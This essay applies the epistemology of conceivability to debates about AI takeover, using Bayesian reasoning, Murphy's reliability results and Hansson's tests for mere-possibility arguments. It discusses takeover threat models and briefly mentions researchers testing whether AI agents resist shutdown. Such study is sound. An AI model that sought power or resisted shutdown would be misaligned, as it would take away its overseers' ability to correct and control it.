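An essay on the website Read the Sequences points out that the probability before a test must be a weighted average of the probabilities after each possible result. The rarer result has less weight, so it has to move the probability further. When successes are common, as with d = 0.9 and f = 0.8, a success raises the probability from 50% to only 53%, while a failure lowers it to 33%. When successes are rare, as with d = 0.2 and f = 0.1, a success raises the probability from 50% to 67%, while a failure lowers it to only 47%.

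A novelist who can imagine nearly anything might have the first pair of rates, and an engineer who rarely imagines things nobody has built might have the second. Suppose the novelist can imagine a takeover and the engineer can't, and neither result influenced the other. The novelist's success multiplies the odds by 9/8 and the engineer's failure multiplies them by 8/9, so together they leave the odds unchanged.

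Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* challenges the view that missing evidence counts only when a search was very likely to find some. Scientists who study the distant past draw conclusions from missing evidence even when they had little chance of finding any. Brewer thinks this is justified because the gap helps them investigate the other assumptions behind a hypothesis. The formula is less demanding than the view Brewer criticises, since it requires only that d be greater than f. But Brewer's suggestion would apply to the engineer, whose failure may reveal an assumption worth checking even though it hardly changes the odds.

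When people can answer that they can't tell, their judgments that things are conceivable can also be evidence of what is possible even if their judgments that things are inconceivable are no evidence of what is impossible. Suppose someone finds possible things conceivable 20% of the time and inconceivable 30% of the time, and finds impossible things conceivable 10% of the time and inconceivable 30% of the time. In the remaining cases they can't tell. When this person finds something conceivable, the odds that it is possible double. When they find something inconceivable, the odds don't change.

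### Murphy's table

Murphy (2006), in *Reliability Connections Between Conceivability and Inconceivability*, asked whether being a reliable judge of conceivability makes someone a reliable judge of inconceivability, and vice versa. He considered only claims on which a thinker would reach a verdict if they tried. He didn't limit these to verdicts already reached, because a good record so far might be luck. He sorted the claims into four groups. The table divides 100 claims among these groups, using invented numbers.

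| | Possible | Impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Thinker finds it conceivable | 60 (right) | 5 (wrong) |
| Thinker finds it inconceivable | 20 (wrong) | 15 (right) |
| Total | 80 | 20 |

Murphy called a method reliable if it produces more true beliefs than false ones. He showed that, by this standard, a thinker who is reliable about what is impossible must also be reliable about what is possible, provided that possible claims are at least as numerous as impossible ones. Reliability about the impossible means that the bottom row of the table contains more impossible claims than possible ones. Since the whole table contains at least as many possible claims as impossible ones, the top row must contain more possible claims than impossible ones.

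The invented numbers show that the converse fails. This thinker is right about 92% of the claims they can conceive (60 of 65), but only 43% of those they can't (15 of 35). Steffensen adds that, if Murphy is right, even perfect reliability about the possible would not be enough. If our thinker had never conceived of anything impossible, all 20 impossible claims would be in the bottom row with the 20 possible ones, so their verdicts of "inconceivable" would still be right only half the time.

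A method can be unreliable in Murphy's sense and still provide good evidence. Before the thinker tries to conceive a claim, the odds that it is possible are 4 to 1. After a failure they are 20 to 15, or 4 to 3, so the claim is still more likely to be possible than not, but much less likely than before. The thinker can conceive 75% of the possible claims (60 of 80) and 25% of the impossible ones (5 of 20), so a success multiplies the odds by three and a failure divides them by three. Success and failure are therefore equally strong evidence in opposite directions. The gap between 92% and 43% arises only because most of the claims were already possible. Someone who called every claim possible without imagining anything would be right 80% of the time.

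Murphy's positive result fails under a stricter standard of reliability, though he thought his results would survive one. A thinker might conceive 14 of 15 possible claims and seem to conceive 5 of 15 impossible ones. Verdicts of "inconceivable" would then be right 10 times out of 11 (91%), but verdicts of "conceivable" only 14 times out of 19 (74%). If reliability requires 90% accuracy, this thinker is reliable about the impossible but not about the possible.

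To argue that possible claims outnumber impossible ones, Murphy first pairs each claim with its denial. At least one claim in each pair is possible. Both "It will rain in Lisbon tomorrow" and "It won't rain in Lisbon tomorrow" are possible, while "There is a round square" is impossible but its denial is possible. The remaining cases are claims that a thinker has judged without judging their denials. Impossible claims could be as numerous as possible ones only if people often found something inconceivable without being willing to call its denial possible, which must be rare.

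Steffensen doubts that this counting works. There are presumably infinitely many possible claims and infinitely many impossible ones, and neither infinity seems larger than the other. Similarly, there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, although the even numbers seem to be only half of them. We can avoid this problem by considering a finite list, such as the claims people have made about AI, but the possible claims on a particular list might be a minority. For example, most designs for perpetual-motion machines that reach a patent office are impossible, even if their inventors can easily imagine them running.

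Perpetual motion conflicts with the laws of nature, and Murphy finds it quite implausible that imagination is reliable about what those laws allow or forbid. This doubt is relevant to AI takeover because much of that dispute is about what machines could do under our laws of physics.

### Claims that are necessary if true

Murphy found an exception for subjects such as mathematics, whose truths could not have been otherwise. If a mathematical claim is possible, it is true and its denial is impossible. He proposed a "tandem rule" for people working on such subjects: they should find a claim conceivable if and only if they find its denial inconceivable. Someone who thinks they can conceive of 91 being prime should therefore test whether they can conceive of it not being prime, and may then notice that it is 7 times 13.

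Whenever people who follow the rule judge a claim conceivable, they also judge its denial inconceivable, and the two judgments are right or wrong together. If eight out of ten of their judgments of conceivability are right, so are eight out of ten of their judgments of inconceivability, which makes them equally reliable about what is possible and what is impossible.

"No program could understand" is arguably a claim of this sort. If Searle is right that handling symbols can't by itself produce meaning, no change in circumstances would make a program understand. So anyone who can conceive that no program could understand should find it inconceivable that one could. Many people can't follow the rule here. It seems to them that no program could understand when they picture the man in the Chinese room, but that one could when they picture a machine that has talked with them for years. At least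 one of these impressions must be mistaken.

The claim "This AI will seek power" is different because its truth depends on how developers trained the system and what the system stands to gain. Both the claim and its denial may be possible, so someone who imagines the AI seeking power has no reason to find its restraint inconceivable. Someone with good judgement about understanding might also have poor judgement about power-seeking. Murphy points out that we normally assess reliability separately for each subject, and don't assume that people with poor colour vision are bad at recognising shapes.

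### Whether one success is enough

One reason to treat the inferences differently is that a single success shows that something is possible, while a failure shows little until the search is complete. But the success has to be genuine, and that is often harder to check than people expect.

Gregory explained how to check it, using the example of striped elephants in Barmby Moor, an English village. We take a relevant claim that is probably true, such as that the village has no striped elephants, suppose that it is true, and try to imagine striped elephants there anyway. We manage this easily, so we repeat the test with other relevant facts until we can reasonably infer that no fact will stop us. Gregory warned that people usually infer possibility from imagination without checking this carefully.

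An imagined takeover needs the same treatment, so we would have to imagine it again with each awkward fact included: people own the hardware, the AI sometimes misjudges how they will react, and other AI systems may be watching it. A story that works only because its author forgot these facts doesn't count. Steffensen noted that nobody can go through every relevant fact, so a successful attempt to imagine a takeover also needs a search, though usually a shorter one than a failed attempt needs.

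Some imagined cases depend on the point in dispute. Gregory considers the argument that consciousness isn't physical because we can imagine a world physically identical to ours but without consciousness. If we suppose that consciousness is physical, we can no longer imagine that world, so the argument has to assume its conclusion. Imagining an AI that really wants power has a similar weakness, since nobody can do it while supposing that Searle is right about programs. But if the imagined AI only behaves as though it wanted power, the story doesn't depend on whether Searle is right.

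*An Imaginative Person's Guide to Objective Modality* gives a subtler reason for trusting successes of imagination more than failures. If I can't imagine something and then learn that a brain injury is the cause, my failure is no longer evidence that the thing is impossible. But if I imagine a talking donkey and then learn that somebody drugged my drink, I have still imagined it, and the essay concludes that I still have my evidence that one is possible. On this view, people who could imagine a takeover would have evidence that one is possible even if they could do so only because of films, whereas sceptics' failure to imagine one wouldn't be evidence of impossibility if it came only from growing up with pocket calculators.

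That asymmetry is weaker than it looks, because people can be wrong about what they have imagined. In an example the essay takes from the philosopher Saul Kripke, some people think they can imagine a stream of photons without light, when they have imagined light that nobody can see. The cause of an apparent success may be a reason to suspect this kind of mistake. If a drug made people feel that they had imagined whatever anyone mentioned, f would be close to 1 and their apparent successes would be worthless as evidence. Similarly, someone who grew up watching films may have imagined robots winning a battle and mistaken that for imagining an AI gaining power.

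The essay's explanation of the asymmetry also has a drawback, because it involves giving up the principle that whatever is possible is necessarily possible. Without that principle, "Some program could understand" might be true without being necessarily true, and Murphy's exception might not cover it.

### Whether imagination is too permissive

Sceptics can argue the opposite, that perhaps we should give people's successes at imagining things less weight than their failures, because people seem able to imagine almost anything, including impossible things. Gregory mentions a barber who shaves exactly those barbers who don't shave themselves. Most people think they can imagine him until someone asks whether he shaves himself, and either answer leads to a contradiction.

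The philosopher Peter Kung developed this worry into a theory. In his view, only three things stop us from imagining something when we aren't forming a mental picture: we are certain that it is false, it is incoherent, or we are unwilling to imagine it. He argued that none of these limits connects our imagination with what is possible, so imagining something in this way is no evidence that it is possible. *Is Imagination Too Liberal for Modal Epistemology?* (2017) objects that reliability is a matter of statistics. It argues that the ease with which people imagine impossible things doesn't matter, because they can also imagine a vast number of things that are unquestionably possible.

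That is true of imagination in general, but most of those successes concern ordinary things, such as being a little taller, so they are weak evidence of the false-alarm rate for stranger claims. The philosophers Peter van Inwagen and Peter Hawke would trust imagination only about everyday matters. An AI takeover falls partly within that limit, since it involves familiar things such as money, computers and persuasion, but it also involves a machine far more intelligent than people, which nobody has any experience of.

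A permissive imagination also weakens both inferences. Suppose d stays at 0.9 while f rises from 0.1 to 0.8. A success then multiplies the odds by about 1.1 instead of 9, and a failure divides them by 2 instead of 9. The sceptic is right that the success loses more of its force, but the failure loses a lot too.

The investor Marc Andreessen makes a more specific objection. As Koçak and colleagues reconstruct it, he argues that stories about AI destroying humanity contradict themselves, because they require an AI capable enough to destroy the world but so limited that faulty code or blind rule-following derails it. If so, people who imagine such an AI are making the same mistake as people who imagine the barber. The objection may succeed against some stories, but the paperclip maximiser isn't contradictory in this way. It understands the world very well and uses that understanding to pursue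 a goal we find absurd. Showing a contradiction would require an argument that a highly intelligent AI can't have such a goal.

Andreessen also calls claims about AI takeover unfalsifiable and says that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. The first complaint is often fair, because nobody can refute a prediction that has no deadline. But a takeover could still happen, and researchers can test some of the steps towards one, such as whether agents resist shutdown. The demand for proof makes sense if it means that someone who thinks a takeover very improbable needs strong evidence to change their mind, which an imagined story seldom provides.

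### Acting on a possibility

Wrongly dismissing a takeover could also do more harm than wrongly fearing one, because humanity could lose its future, whereas a false alarm might only delay some useful technology. This can be a good reason to take precautions even against something we think very unlikely.

Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, studied such reasoning in debates about nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small devices. He called it a mere possibility argument, which says that we should not develop a technology because it can lead to a terrible result. Some of these arguments are sensible. For example, a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, holds it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when someone warns him that it could be loaded. He should put it down, even though there is no reason to think that it is loaded.

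The trouble is that anyone can produce such arguments without limit. Almost any action could start a quarrel that eventually led to a war. Hansson warned against considering only the possibilities that other people have happened to mention, and against choosing only those that support what we already believe. He proposed two tests:

- Could the technology also have an opposite effect that is at least as plausible and as important?
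- Would a result at least as bad be just as plausible without the technology?

One of his examples for the first test is a brain implant, which might let someone control another person's behaviour but might also let a disabled person move again. For the second test, he considers the fear that nanotechnology will widen the gap between rich and poor. Any useful new technology might do that, so it isn't a good reason to stop nanotechnology in particular.

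An AI takeover does well on the second test, because it can't happen if nobody builds AI, although people could still permanently lose their freedom to a human dictatorship. The first test is harder to pass, because AI might also help prevent a pandemic or some other catastrophe, whereas the visitor gains nothing worth having by pulling the trigger. Even if the case for stopping AI development fails this test, there may be a good case for a precaution that has few drawbacks and keeps most of AI's benefits.

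When we can estimate probabilities, we can separate the question of what to do from what to believe. Suppose a precaution would certainly prevent a takeover, and the takeover would be 10,000 times as bad as the burden of taking the precaution. The precaution is worth taking if the probability of a takeover is more than 1 in 10,000. Someone who puts the probability at 1 in 1,000 should take it while still believing that no takeover will happen. If the takeover would be a hundred times worse, the threshold would fall to 1 in 1,000,000, but a takeover would be no more likely. The same reasoning applies to people who can't imagine a takeover, unless they treat that failure as such strong evidence against one that they put the probability below the threshold.

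### What consistency requires

Sceptics who dismiss imagined takeovers because people can imagine anything are assuming a high false-alarm rate. If their own imaginations work the same way, they also have to discount their own failures to imagine a takeover. They can reply that they are stricter and accept a story only once they see how each step would work. This would lower their false-alarm rate, but it would probably lower their hit rate too, and if their hit rate is low, their failures are weak evidence that a takeover is impossible.

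People who fear a takeover sometimes tell sceptics that failing to imagine something shows nothing about whether it is possible. If that were true of everyone, d would equal f for everyone, and their own success in imagining a takeover would show nothing either. They would do better to argue that such failures are weak evidence because d is low, but they then have to show that f is lower still in their own case. They could do so by putting the awkward facts into their stories and inviting sceptics to look for a step that couldn't happen. Past predictions about machines give a rough idea of how often sceptics miss possibilities, but much less idea of how often people imagine impossible things.

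Even a perfectly imagined takeover would show only that a takeover is possible. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a takeover is possible, and a 2% chance that it will happen if it is possible. Their overall probability of a takeover is then 1%. Proof that a takeover is possible would raise this to 2%, and the engineer's failure to imagine one would lower it to about 0.94%. Whether the 2% should instead be 0.02% or 40% depends on what AI systems are like and how people build and control them.
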